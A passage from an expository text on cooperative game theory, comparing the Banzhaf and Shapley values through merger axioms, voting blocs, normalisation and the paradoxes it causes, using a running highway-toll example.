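Feltkamp (1995), in *Alternative Axiomatic Characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf Values*, extended the theorem to all coalitional games and showed that a condition weaker than additivity is enough. In a general game, the required total is the sum of all the players' marginal contributions, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the running example, A's four contributions add up to 210, B's to 150 and C's to 90, so the total is 450/4 = 112.5.

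But this calculation is the Banzhaf formula added up over the players, so the axiom already assumes the Banzhaf total. The same method would single out many other rules. If we required the shares to add up to the sum of the last contributions, 270 in the example, the same proof would show that each player must receive his or her last contribution. The theorem identifies the total that goes with the Banzhaf value but gives little reason to want that total.

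Haimanko sees a similar weakness in the usual derivations of the Shapley–Shubik index, which assume from the start that total power is 1. This objection is weaker when there is money to divide, because v(N) is then the amount available, whatever rule we choose. In a vote, nothing apart from the choice of rule determines either index's total.

### Merging two players

Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, found a replacement that does not involve the total. It concerns two players who merge and then act as one. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value*, pictures one player sitting on the other's shoulders, so that a coalition gets both or neither. The merged game has one fewer player. A coalition that includes the merged player earns what it earned with both original players, and all other coalitions earn what they did before.

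A value is 2-efficient if, whenever two players merge into one, the merged player receives what the two received in total before. Suppose that B and C, the operators at the two ends of the highway, merge. The new firm and A each earn nothing alone and 120 together, so both values give each of them 60. Under the Banzhaf value, B and C received 37.5 + 22.5 = 60 before the merger, so their total doesn't change. Under the Shapley value, they received 40 + 25 = 65, so the merger costs them 5.

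The other two possible mergers follow the same pattern. Each merger leaves only two players, and under both values the merged player gets its stand-alone worth plus half the surplus.

| Merger | Merged player's share | Pair's total before, Banzhaf | Pair's total before, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 + 60/2 = 90 | 90 | 95 |
| A and C | 30 + 90/2 = 75 | 75 | 80 |
| B and C | 0 + 120/2 = 60 | 60 | 65 |

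A merger can also increase the merging voters' combined Shapley value. If Q and R merge in the three-voter majority game, they have two of the three votes and decide every outcome, so their joint index is 1. Before the merger, their Shapley–Shubik indices added up to 2/3, while their Banzhaf indices already added up to 1.

The difference arises from how the two values divide a coalition's dividend. Under the Shapley value, two members of a coalition of t players together receive 2/t of its dividend. After they merge, the coalition has t − 1 members and the pair receives 1/(t − 1). If t is at least 3, this share is smaller, so the merger lowers the pair's payoff from a positive dividend and raises it from a negative one. Under the Banzhaf value, the pair receives 2/2ᵗ⁻¹ of the dividend before the merger and 1/2ᵗ⁻² after it, which are equal.

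The Banzhaf value has this property because of its weights. Let S be any coalition without B and C. The two can join S in either order, and in each order their contributions add up to what the merged player contributes to S, so the four contributions add up to twice that amount. The Banzhaf value gives each of the four a weight of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Their weighted sum is therefore the merged player's contribution times 1/2ⁿ⁻², which is the Banzhaf weight in a game with one player fewer.

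Now let the weight w(s) depend on the size s of the coalition joined. The worth of S with B but without C enters the pair's total twice, with weight w(s) when B joins S and with weight −w(s + 1) when C joins S and B. This worth does not appear in the merged game, so the two terms must cancel, which requires w(s) = w(s + 1). For values of this kind, 2-efficiency therefore requires every coalition to have the same weight, whereas efficiency requires every coalition size to have the same total weight. Both requirements can hold in games with two players but not in larger ones.

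### Why the grand total still changes

Suppose the players merge two at a time until only one is left. That player is a dummy and receives the v(N) it earns. If no merger changes the merging pair's total, it may seem that the original shares must also have added up to v(N).

The argument is incomplete because a merger also changes the outsiders' shares. It makes every coalition that contains both partners smaller by one member, and under the Banzhaf value this doubles each outsider's part of that coalition's dividend. When B and C merge, A's part of the 30 from trips along the whole road rises from 7.5 to 15. This raises A's share from 52.5 to 60 and the total from 112.5 to 120.

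In three-player unanimity, each player has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. If two players merge, they keep their joint 1/2, but the outsider's value rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the total rises from 3/4 to 1. Under three-player majority rule, a merger lowers the outsider's value from 1/2 to 0, because the outsider can no longer affect the result, and the total falls from 3/2 to 1.

For the same reason, the property does not extend to mergers of three players. In four-player unanimity each player has 1/8, so three of them have 3/8 together. If these three merge, they become one of two players who must agree, and their share is 1/2. If we carry out the merger in two steps, the gain comes from the first. When the first two players merge, their joint share stays at 1/4, but the third player is still an outsider, whose share rises from 1/8 to 1/4. The second merger preserves the sum of these two shares,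 which is 1/2.

Three players can also lose by merging. Under majority rule with five voters, each has a Banzhaf index of 3/8, so three of them have 9/8 in total. If those three merge, they become a dictator with an index of 1. Casajus points out that efficiency is the corresponding property for a merger of all n players, which leaves the sum of the Shapley shares unchanged.

The appeal of 2-efficiency depends on the use. If a regulator divides tolls by the Shapley value, an owner of both B and C earns 5 more by registering them as two companies instead of one. The Banzhaf value removes this incentive for pairs, but not for larger groups, and only if nobody rescales the shares to add up to 120.

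In voting, the property is less obviously right. Q and R gain complete control by merging, yet their total Banzhaf index stays at 1. Before the merger, if all three voters toss coins, both Q and R are decisive a quarter of the time, exactly one of them is decisive half the time, and neither is decisive in the remaining quarter. Adding their indices counts the cases where both are decisive twice, which offsets the cases where neither is. The merger raises the chance that at least one of them can decide the vote from 3/4 to 1, so someone who cares about this chance will not see it as neutral.

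### Voting blocs

Voters can also form an alliance without giving up their separate votes inside it. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied blocs whose members first vote among themselves and then all support the side that won. Gelman measured each voter's power over the final result by the Banzhaf index. With nine voters and majority rule, the results were:

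| Arrangement | Power inside a bloc | Power outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

The first three voters to form a bloc gain at the expense of the other six. Those six can then raise their power from 0.156 to 0.250 by forming two more blocs, but this leaves all nine voters worse off than they were without blocs. Gelman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does so. The three blocs could restore everyone's power by dissolving, but then three voters would again gain by forming a bloc. Gelman conjectures that no arrangement is stable if voters keep making changes that immediately benefit them.

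Majority rule with equal votes already gives the largest possible Banzhaf total, so no system of blocs can raise the average. The Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1, so by that measure blocs only move power between voters.

Gelman also found that voters gain nothing by forming blocs of two, which follows from 2-efficiency. In the nine-voter example, a bloc of two acts as a merged player with power 2 × 0.273 = 0.547. If a coin toss settles ties inside the bloc, each member has a probability of 1/2 of determining its position, so each member's power is still 0.273.

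A bloc of three has a joint power of 0.781, slightly less than the 0.820 its members had in total when they voted separately. Each member still gains, because the bloc's internal vote is a three-voter majority game, whose Banzhaf indices add up to 3/2 rather than 1. Each member decides that vote half the time and so has a power of half of 0.781, or 0.391.

Members of larger bodies have a stronger incentive to form a bloc. Gelman calculates that the best size for a single bloc is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters. In a body of 1,000, a bloc of about 44 would raise each bloc member's chance of deciding the result from about 2.5% to 10%. If everyone joined blocs, each member's chance would fall to about 2%.

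These figures assume that voters are evenly divided. A bloc of like-minded voters seldom has a close internal vote, so its members gain little or no power of this kind, even if the bloc helps them win.

### Lehrer's theorem and the step from two players to many

Lehrer proved that the Banzhaf value is the only value for general games that satisfies additivity, symmetry, the dummy player axiom and a weaker version of 2-efficiency. The weaker version requires only that two players never lose by merging. Lehrer also proved a similar theorem for simple games, with the transfer axiom in place of additivity.

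Casajus gives a short argument that the weaker requirement is enough. Suppose that merging B and C strictly raised their total in some game. If we reverse the sign of every coalition's worth, then by additivity every share changes sign too, so the same merger would strictly lower their total in the reversed game. This would violate Lehrer's axiom, so the merger must leave the total unchanged in both games.

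Lehrer also observed that 2-efficiency determines a value in every game once we know it in two-player games. In the running example, the table of mergers shows that A and B must receive 90 together, A and C 75, and B and C 60. Adding these figures counts every player twice, so the three shares must add up to (90 + 75 + 60)/2 = 112.5. Subtracting each pair's total from 112.5 gives the third player's share, which is 52.5 for A, 37.5 for B and 22.5 for C. Four-player games then follow from three-player ones in the same way, and so on.

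In *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, Casajus and Takeng (2024) state this observation as a two-axiom theorem. The first axiom gives each player in a two-player game his or her stand-alone worth plus half the surplus, and the second is 2-efficiency. The Shapley value also satisfies the first axiom, so the two values differ only in how they extend this split to larger games. Balanced contributions and efficiency determine the Shapley value of a game from its values in the games where one player has left, while 2-efficiency determines the Banzhaf value from its values in the games where two players have merged.

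### Removing axioms

Nowak's *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (1997) proves a counterpart to Young's theorem. The Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies symmetry, the dummy player axiom, 2-efficiency and Young's condition that a player's share depends only on the player's own marginal contributions.

The first step of the proof is to find each member's share in a unanimity game. Merging two of the t members gives a unanimity game on t − 1 members. By 2-efficiency, the pair's total equals one member's share in that smaller game, and by symmetry each of the two gets half of it. Each member's share is therefore 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

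The rest of the proof follows Young's induction on the number of nonzero dividends, except for players who belong to every coalition with a dividend. Young finds their shares from efficiency and symmetry, whereas Nowak merges each such player with another whose share is already known. In the running example, B is missing from AC, so we know from an earlier step that B gets 37.5. In the smaller game where A and B have merged, they get 90 together, so A gets 52.5.

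Without additivity, Lehrer's weaker requirement that mergers never hurt the pair is not enough to single out the Banzhaf value. Nowak's counterexample is the rule that pays each player their smallest marginal contribution. This rule treats interchangeable players equally, pays dummies correctly and depends only on a player's own contributions. It also meets Lehrer's requirement, because a merged player's contribution is always the sum of one contribution by each partner, and so is at least the sum of each partner's smallest. In the running example, all three players would receive 0, but A and B would together receive 60 after merging.

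Casajus then showed that two of Nowak's four axioms, the dummy player axiom and 2-efficiency, are enough to single out the Banzhaf value. In the same paper, which appeared as a journal article in 2012, Casajus withdrew an earlier claim that every axiom in a similar, longer list was needed.

Lehrer's observation reduces the proof to showing that the two axioms force the usual split in two-player games. If players X and Y earn 60 together and nothing apart, merging them leaves one player, a dummy who earns 60, so the shares of X and Y must add up to 60. We must still prove, without assuming symmetry, that the shares are equal.

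For this, bring in a third player, Z, and suppose that the three earn 60 if they all cooperate and nothing otherwise. Call their shares x, y and z. If Z merges into X, the original game between X and Y results, so X's share in that game is x + z. If Z merges into Y, exactly the same game results, so Y's share in it is y + z. Since these two shares add up to 60,

x + y + 2z = 60.

The same argument for the other two pairs gives 2x + y + z = 60 and x + 2y + z = 60. The only solution is x = y = z = 15, so X and Y each receive 15 + 15 = 30 in the original game.

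The three-player game is more complicated when the two players also earn something alone. Casajus moves the difference between their stand-alone worths to an extra dummy player, whose share we know, and merges that player back in at the end.

Therefore, no value on all coalitional games satisfies the dummy player axiom, 2-efficiency and efficiency together. Efficiency would require x + y + z = 60, but subtracting this from each of the equations above gives x = y = z = 0, which contradicts it. Under any rule that divides a fixed sum and gives dummy players what they earn alone, some mergers of two players must change the pair's total.

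Neither of Casajus's two axioms follows from the other. The Shapley value satisfies the dummy player axiom but not 2-efficiency. The rule that gives every player v(N)/2ⁿ⁻¹ is 2-efficient, because a merger halves the divisor. In the running example it gives each player 30, and any two who merge get 60 together. But it violates the dummy player axiom, because a player's share doesn't depend on what that player contributes, and a null player would also receive 30.

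### How symmetry follows from mergers

The axioms that single out the Banzhaf value need not include symmetry, because Casajus proved that 2-efficiency implies it, even in the strong form that a player's share cannot depend on the player's name. We can see why by adding a null player K to any game containing a player B. Merging B and K gives back the original game if the merged player is called B, and the same game with K in B's place if the merged player is called K. In both cases, 2-efficiency requires the merged player to receive what B and K together received before merging, so the name does not affect the share.

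This argument requires that the merged player can take either partner's name. Nowak instead treats the merged player as a new player with its own name. Casajus and Takeng note that this apparent technicality may matter, citing work by José María Alonso-Meijide and co-authors.

### Does the theorem hold for votes?

The proof uses auxiliary games that may fall outside a narrower class, so a theorem about all coalitional games may not hold within that class. Casajus proved that the two axioms still suffice for superadditive games, the class that Young studied. They also suffice for superadditive simple games, the votes in which two separate groups cannot both win.

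They do not suffice for the class of all games with worths of 0 and 1, which includes games where adding a member can turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Consider the rule that equals the Banzhaf value when the grand coalition wins and gives everyone 0 when it loses. A merger never changes whether the grand coalition wins, so this rule is 2-efficient. It also satisfies the dummy player axiom. But if player 1 wins alone and loses when player 2 joins, the rule gives player 1 0, while the Banzhaf value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. The introduction to Casajus's working paper says the reverse about superadditive and simple games, but the proofs establish the results given here.

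The failure does not affect the usual applications of the Banzhaf index, because under ordinary voting rules, more support does not turn a win into a loss. Casajus covers the wider class by adding either the transfer axiom or Nowak's condition on marginal contributions.

For votes, *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* (2018) uses a weaker requirement than 2-efficiency. The requirement is only that the total power of any two players in a vote equal the power of some single player in some vote, not necessarily the vote that results from merging them. This weaker condition has to be combined with more axioms, namely transfer, symmetry, the dummy player axiom and a positivity condition.

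### Keeping the set of players fixed

A merger reduces the number of players, so 2-efficiency doesn't constrain a rule defined for only one set of players. Several authors have replaced mergers with agreements that leave both partners in the game. In a proxy agreement, for example, one partner acts for both and the other becomes a null player. The corresponding axiom requires the pair's total payoff to stay the same.

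*Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2014) reports a theorem by Casajus that any one of three such neutrality axioms, combined with the dummy player axiom, singles out the Banzhaf value unless there are exactly two players. With two players, proxy neutrality requires only that they share v(N), in any proportion. *Equal treatment, symmetry and Banzhaf value axiomatizations* (2002) combines related neutrality conditions with equal treatment, the dummy player axiom and the condition on marginal contributions.

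Béal and colleagues use an axiom, strong transfer invariance, that does not involve agreements between players. If the worth of one coalition containing a player falls and the worth of another coalition containing that player rises by the same amount, the player's share must not change. This axiom and the dummy player axiom single out the Banzhaf value for any fixed set of players.

In the running example, the proof for A takes one step. The coalitions A, AB, AC and ABC are worth 0, 60, 30 and 120, and coalitions without A earn nothing. We can take 7.5 from AB and 67.5 from ABC, and give 52.5 to A alone and 22.5 to AC, so that all four are worth 52.5. A then adds 52.5 to every coalition it joins, which makes it a dummy. The dummy player axiom gives A 52.5 in this new game, and by strong transfer invariance A must have had the same share in the original game. Similar transfers can replace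 any player's contributions in any game with their average.

The proof is short because strong transfer invariance already assumes that coalition size does not matter. Otherwise, shifting worth between coalitions of different sizes could change a player's share. Béal and colleagues state this assumption explicitly when they interpret the axiom. The Shapley value violates the axiom because it gives A's contribution to the pair BC twice the weight of A's contribution to B alone. Anyone who thinks the last player to join deserves more weight will reject the axiom for the same reason they would reject the Banzhaf formula. 2-efficiency is less direct, since it does not refer to coalition sizes and the equal weights emerge only from the proof.

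### What players do to each other's shares

Casajus and Takeng ask whether similar theorems hold for the effects that players have on one another. B's second-order contribution to A is the amount by which B's presence changes A's marginal contribution. When C is absent, A adds nothing without B and 60 with B, so this contribution is 60. When C is present, A adds 30 without B and 120 with B, so it is 90. The corresponding payoff is the amount by which B's presence changes A's share. Under the Banzhaf value, A receives 15 without B and 52.5 with B, so this payoff is 37.5.

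Second-order 2-efficiency requires the separate effects of two players on a third player's share to add up to their effect when merged into one player. Under the Banzhaf value, B's presence raises A's share by 37.5, and C's presence raises it by 22.5, from 30 to 52.5. The merged player raises A's share from 0 to 60, which equals 37.5 + 22.5. The Shapley value does not meet this requirement, because the separate effects are 40 and 25, which add up to 65, while the merged player's effect is still 60.

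Another axiom, the second-order dummy axiom, applies when B changes A's contribution by the same amount whichever other players are present. It requires A's share to change by half that amount when B joins. On a highway with no trips along the whole road, B always raises A's contribution by 60, so B's presence must raise A's share by 30. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both satisfy this axiom.

Casajus and Takeng prove that the second-order dummy axiom can replace the ordinary one in the theorem with 2-efficiency. If second-order 2-efficiency also replaces ordinary 2-efficiency, we must add an axiom that the player in a one-player game receives what he or she earns. Without it, we could add 1 to everyone's Banzhaf share in every game and still satisfy the other axioms, since removing a player would change the others' shares by the same amounts as before.

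These theorems also hold for games with worths of 0 and 1 in which extra support can turn a win into a loss. The rule that is a counterexample to the earlier theorem for these games fails the second-order dummy axiom. In the game that player 1 wins only when alone, player 2's arrival lowers player 1's contribution from 1 to 0. The axiom therefore requires player 1's share to fall by 1/2, but it falls by 1 under that rule.

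## Can the Banzhaf shares be rescaled to add up, and what is lost?

The Banzhaf shares of A, B and C add up to 112.5, which is 7.5 less than the 120 to be divided. We can close the gap by multiplying every share by the same factor or by adding the same amount to every share. Either method makes the shares efficient and still treats interchangeable players equally. By Shapley's theorem, only the Shapley value combines these two properties with additivity and the null player axiom, so each method must violate at least one of those axioms: multiplying violates additivity, and adding violates the null player axiom.

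### Multiplying every share

The normalised Banzhaf value is a player's Banzhaf value times v(N), divided by the sum of all the players' Banzhaf values. In the running example, the factor is 120/112.5 = 16/15, which turns 52.5, 37.5 and 22.5 into 56, 40 and 24. These are close to the Shapley values of 55, 40 and 25. The two measures are also close in Napel's example, where the voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes. The normalised Banzhaf indices are 0.44, 0.20, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and the Shapley–Shubik indices are the same to two decimal places, except that the largest voter's is 0.45.

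Rescaling keeps the ratios between players, and a null player still gets 0. Additivity fails because each game has its own factor. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1 if all three cooperate and nothing otherwise. Each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so rescaling by 4/3 gives each player 1/3. In a second game, player 1 earns 1 alone and the others add nothing, so player 1 gets 1. Player 1's rescaled values in the two games add up to 4/3. But in the sum of the two games, the Banzhaf values are 5/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which total 7/4, while the grand coalition is worth 2. The factor is therefore 8/7, and player 1 gets 10/7 instead of 4/3.

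On the highway, the shares therefore depend on how the tolls are accounted for. If they settle each kind of trip separately, the normalised value splits each toll equally among the segments used, as the Shapley value does, and the totals are 55, 40 and 25. If they put all the tolls into one account, the totals are 56, 40 and 24, so A will prefer a single account and C will prefer three separate ones.

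Van den Brink and van der Laan (2001) point out in *A Class of Consistent Share Functions for Games in Coalition Structure* that the normalised value also loses the dummy player property. Suppose a dummy player adds 10 to every coalition he or she joins, and three other players have a separate venture worth 10. If the venture needs all three of them, the Banzhaf values are 10 for the dummy and 2.5 for each of the others, a total of 17.5. Scaling these up to the 20 that all four players earn together gives the dummy 11.43. If any two of the three can earn the 10, the others have 5 each, the total is 25, and scaling down to 20 leaves the dummy with 8. The dummy's share therefore depends on a venture in which he or she has no part, which also violates Young's condition that a player's share depend only on that player's own contributions.

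Rescaling also removes 2-efficiency, the property that most distinguishes the Banzhaf value. B and C's normalised shares are 40 and 24, a total of 64, but if they merge, the new firm and A get 60 each. B and C lose the same amount if both stay in the game and one acts as the other's proxy. *Collusion properties of values* reports that such agreements never change the sum of two players' Banzhaf values, though they can lower the sum of their Shapley values. The normalised value therefore shares this weakness with the Shapley value, although in this example the merger lowers B and C's total by 4, compared with 5 under the Shapley value.

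### When the total is zero

The normalised value is undefined when the Banzhaf values add up to 0. In a monotone game, where adding members never lowers a coalition's worth, no contribution is negative, so the total is 0 only if every coalition earns nothing. Van den Brink and van der Laan restrict the value to monotone games and give everyone 0 when all worths are 0.

Without the restriction, the trouble extends beyond a few isolated games. Suppose three players each earn 1 alone, every pair earns 0, and all three together earn 1. Each player's contributions are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so every Banzhaf value is 0 and multiplying them by any factor cannot make them add up to 1. In *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, Pitz and Ferraz (2026) set their own rescaled index to 0 for every player in such cases, which leaves the 1 undivided.

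If the third player earns 1.1 alone, the Banzhaf values become −0.025, −0.025 and 0.025, and the factor is −40. The rescaled shares are then 1, 1 and −1, so the player with the highest Banzhaf value gets the lowest share. If the third player earns 0.9 alone, the Banzhaf values and the factor all change sign, and the shares are again 1, 1 and −1. By symmetry, a small change in the first player's earnings gives −1, 1 and 1. So no choice of shares at the exact tie could make the rule continuous there.

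### What can take the place of additivity?

Two papers from 1998 supply axioms for the rescaled value. In *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*, van der Laan and van den Brink (1998) characterise the two values with similar axioms. *Axiomatization of a class of share functions for n-person games* uses share functions, which give each player a fraction of the total instead of an amount, with the fractions adding up to 1. In the running example, the Banzhaf fractions are 7/15 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/5 for C, whether we start from the original or the normalised values.

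Van den Brink and van der Laan's 2001 paper restates the main theorem. Null players get a fraction of 0, interchangeable players get equal fractions, and a weighted version of additivity replaces the usual one. When we add two games, a player's fraction in the sum must be the average of the player's fractions in the two games, weighted by the size of each game. Only the Shapley fractions satisfy these axioms if we measure a game's size by v(N), and only the Banzhaf fractions do if we measure it by the Banzhaf total.

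The earlier example shows how the weights work. Player 1's fraction is 1/3 in the game that needs all three players and 1 in the game that player 1 wins alone. Both games are worth 1, so weighting by v(N) gives an average of 2/3, or 4/3 of the 2 they have to share. The Banzhaf totals are 3/4 and 1, which give

(3/4 × 1/3 + 1 × 1)/(3/4 + 1) = 5/7,

or 10/7 of the 2.

The proof is Shapley's with one change. In a unanimity game on t players, the first two axioms give each member a fraction of 1/t. Multiplying each fraction by the size of the game turns weighted additivity into ordinary additivity, so we can add up the results for all the dividends. We move any negative dividends to the other side of the equation, so that adding members never lowers a coalition's worth in any of the games involved.

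The theorem shows what the normalised value assumes, but it is a weak argument for using that value. Weighting games by their Banzhaf totals already assumes that these totals measure something important, a problem the total power axiom shares. With any other positive weights on coalition sizes, the same proof would single out another rule. When there is money to divide, v(N) is the more natural measure of a game's size, and it leads to the Shapley value.

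One practical advantage of fractions is that we can multiply them. Van den Brink and van der Laan use this for games in which players belong to fixed blocs. They multiply each bloc's fraction in a game between blocs by the player's fraction in a game inside the bloc. If B and C form a bloc, it gets half of the 120 and A gets the other half. In the game inside the bloc, B, C and the pair are each worth the average of what they add with and without A, which is 30 for B, 15 for C and 60 for the pair. The Banzhaf fractions in this game are 5/8 and 3/8, so B gets 37.5 and C gets 22.5. These are their original Banzhaf values, and with A's 60 the shares now add up to 120.

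### Adding the same amount to every share

The other method divides the gap equally. In the running example, each player gets a third of 7.5, so the shares rise to 55, 40 and 25, which is the Shapley value. Equal division gives the Shapley value in every three-player game, because the gap is always a quarter of the grand coalition's dividend, and splitting it equally raises each player's part of that dividend from a quarter to a third.

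With four players, the correction can change the share of a player who had no part in creating the gap. In the unanimity game on players 1, 2 and 3, the Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. They add up to 1/4 less than the total of 1, so the correction gives each player an extra 1/16. Players 1, 2 and 3 then get 5/16 each, and player 4, who adds nothing to any coalition, gets 1/16. If players 1, 2 and 3 decide by majority instead, their Banzhaf indices add up to 3/2, so the correction takes 1/8 from each of the four players. Player 4 then has an index of −1/8, which is hard to interpret as a measure of power.

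Unlike rescaling by multiplication, this method is additive, because the gap is a sum over dividends. Each operator of a highway would get the same total whether the tolls were shared out in one account or in several. But an operator whose segment carries no traffic could get a share of the tolls.

### The least-squares meaning of the equal correction

The equal correction also solves an approximation problem. Suppose we give each player a score and predict a coalition's worth by adding its members' scores to a constant. *Approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions* (Hammer and Holzman, 1992) studies the scores and constant that minimise the sum of squared errors over all coalitions. Each player belongs to half of all coalitions, and to half of those that contain any other given player. The best score for a player is therefore the average worth of the coalitions with that player minus the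 average worth of those without, which is the Banzhaf value.

In the running example the best constant is −30, so the formula gives −30 + 112.5 = 82.5 for the grand coalition, which is worth 120. That error may be acceptable in an approximation, but a division of money must pay out exactly 120, without a constant. If we drop the constant and require the prices to add up to v(N), the best prices are the Banzhaf values plus the equal correction.

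To see why, take the shares 55, 40 and 25. The error for a coalition is its worth minus the sum of its members' shares. The errors are −55, −40 and −25 for A, B and C alone, −35 for AB, −50 for AC, −65 for BC and 0 for the grand coalition. For each player, the errors of the coalitions containing that player add up to −140. If these sums differed between players, moving a little money from one player to another would reduce the sum of the squared errors. For any number of players, the sums are equal only if every share differs from the player's Banzhaf value by the same amount.

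| Shares of A, B and C | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| 55, 40, 25 (equal correction) | 13,200 |
| 56, 40, 24 (proportional rescaling) | 13,204 |
| 40, 40, 40 (equal division) | 14,100 |

In *The least square prenucleolus and the least square nucleolus*, Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1996) arrived at the same rule by considering complaints. A coalition has a complaint when it could earn more alone than its members receive, and the error measures the size of that complaint. The average error is the same for every efficient division, so minimising the squared errors makes the complaints as equal as possible.

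The method gives the squared error for a pair of players the same weight as the squared error for a group of nine. *The family of least square values for transferable utility games*, a 1998 paper by Ruiz and others, lets the weight depend on the size of the coalition. The Shapley value belongs to the resulting family. For four players, it gives errors for pairs half the weight of errors for single players and trios. For three players, its weights are all equal, which is another way to see why the equal correction gives the Shapley value in that case.

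### Is the Banzhaf value a mixture of Shapley and equal division?

The equal correction moves the Banzhaf value towards equal division. In the unanimity game on nine of ten players, the Banzhaf shares add up to 9/256, and the correction splits the remaining 247/256 equally among all ten. Each of the nine then gets 0.100, and the tenth, a null player, gets 0.096. In any unanimity game on t players, the corrected rule divides t/2ᵗ⁻¹ equally among those t players and the rest equally among all players.

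*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* measures how close the unscaled Banzhaf value is to a fixed mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, using the distance described earlier, which adds squared differences over all unanimity games. Such mixtures guarantee null players part of an equal share. The table below shows the weight of equal division in the nearest mixture, and how much of the squared distance between the Shapley and Banzhaf values disappears when we replace the Shapley value with that mixture.

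| Players | Weight of equal division | Squared distance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 51% |

With three players, the mixture of the Shapley value and equal division nearest to the Banzhaf value is the Shapley value itself. This is because the Shapley and Banzhaf values differ only in how they treat the grand coalition's dividend, and equal division splits that dividend in the same way as the Shapley value. As the number of players grows, the weight of equal division approaches 1, but the fraction of the distance that mixing removes approaches only one half. The rest comes from the gap between the sum of the Banzhaf shares and what the grand coalition earns, which no mixture of two efficient rules can reproduce.

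With 20 players, a typical unanimity game has about ten members, and the Banzhaf value gives each of them only 1/512. The other two rules must distribute a total of 1, and spreading it equally over all 20 players comes closer to these tiny amounts than dividing it among the ten members. The Banzhaf value's closeness to equal division therefore doesn't show that it is egalitarian in large games. The result also depends on counting every unanimity game equally. Most of these games involve large coalitions, so the distance is a poor guide to a highway where most trips use only one or two segments.

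### Power that rises when votes are lost

In voting, rescaling does no harm as long as we compare voters under a single rule. For example, if one representative on a county board has twice the power of another before rescaling, the same is true afterwards. Weber notes that most applications of the Banzhaf index had used the normalised version.

Rescaling can affect comparisons between voting rules. When three voters move from majority rule to unanimity, each voter's normalised index stays at 1/3, so Felsenthal and Machover's objection to the Shapley–Shubik index applies here too. Napel warns that normalising destroys both the index's probabilistic meaning and the transfer property. That property requires P's indices under two rules to have the same sum as P's indices under the rule that either is met and the rule that both are met. P's normalised index is 1/2 if P and Q must agree and 1/2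 if P and R must agree, which sum to 1. It is 3/5 if either pair is enough and 1/3 if all three must agree, which sum to 14/15.

A voter's normalised index can even move in the opposite direction to the voter's number of votes. Suppose A has 12 votes, B has 10 and five small voters have 2 each, and a motion needs 22 votes. A can pass it with B, or with all five small voters. The table shows how A's index changes if A takes over one small voter's two votes, or instead gives one vote to B.

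| | A's normalised Banzhaf index | A's Banzhaf index | A's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | 0.478 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| A takes over a small voter | 0.472 | 0.531 | 0.533 |
| A gives one vote to B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The fall after the takeover is an example of the bloc paradox, and the rise after the gift is an example of the donation paradox. After the takeover, A has a swing more often, but the total of all the indices rises by a larger proportion, from 1.078 to 1.125. After the gift, A has a swing less often, but the small voters become null players and the total falls to 1. A's power to change the result moves in the expected direction both times, and only dividing by the total reverses it.

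The unscaled Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index never show either paradox. Whenever A could turn a loss into a win, with or without the small voter's support, the combined bloc could do the same, so it has a swing at least as often as A had, whatever the probability that the others are in favour. When A gives votes away, no coalition without A loses votes and no coalition with A gains any, so every swing A has afterwards was already a swing before.

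Weber found a much more extreme case of the donation paradox. Three large voters have weights of 40 + e, 30 and 20, a great many tiny voters share the rest of a total of 100, and a motion needs 55 to pass. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, almost exactly half of the tiny voters are in favour because there are so many of them. They contribute 5 − e/2, so the large voters need 50 + e/2 between them. The first voter can reach this with either of the others but not alone. The distribution of power therefore depends on whether the second and third voters, who have 50 together, can win without the first.

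If e is slightly above 0, the second and third large voters cannot win without the first. The first has a swing in three of four cases and the other two each have a swing in one of four, so their indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. If e is slightly below 0, any two of the three can win, and each has an index of 1/2. In both cases the tiny voters almost never decide the result, and their combined index approaches 0 as their number grows. The normalised indices of the large voters therefore approach 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 when e is positive, and 1/3 each when it is negative.

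If e is exactly 0, the second and third voters need half of the tiny voters to win without the first. With k tiny voters, the chance that the second and third are in favour and the first is against is 1/8, and the chance that a given tiny voter then decides the result is about √(2/(πk)). The tiny voters' combined index is therefore about √(2k/π)/8, which grows without limit as k increases. The indices of the large voters approach 5/8, 3/8 and 3/8, halfway between the other two cases. Normalising divides these by the growing total, so all three normalised indices approach 0.

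With 10,000 tiny voters, the effect is already dramatic:

| Weight of the first voter | Normalised Banzhaf index | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.365 |
| 40 | 0.055 | 0.62 | 0.375 |
| 41 | 0.600 | 0.75 | 0.390 |

The first voter can raise its normalised index from 5.5% to 33% by giving up one of its 40 units of weight. Weber attributed this to the players' inconsistent beliefs about when they join, and took it as an argument against using the Banzhaf value to measure power at all. The table supports only an argument against dividing by the total, because the unscaled index rises with the voter's weight, as it should. That index does change abruptly, by a quarter between weights of 39 and 41, but this is because the calculation assumes that 10,000 people vote independently and always split almost evenly.

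### Indices that weight some coalitions more than others

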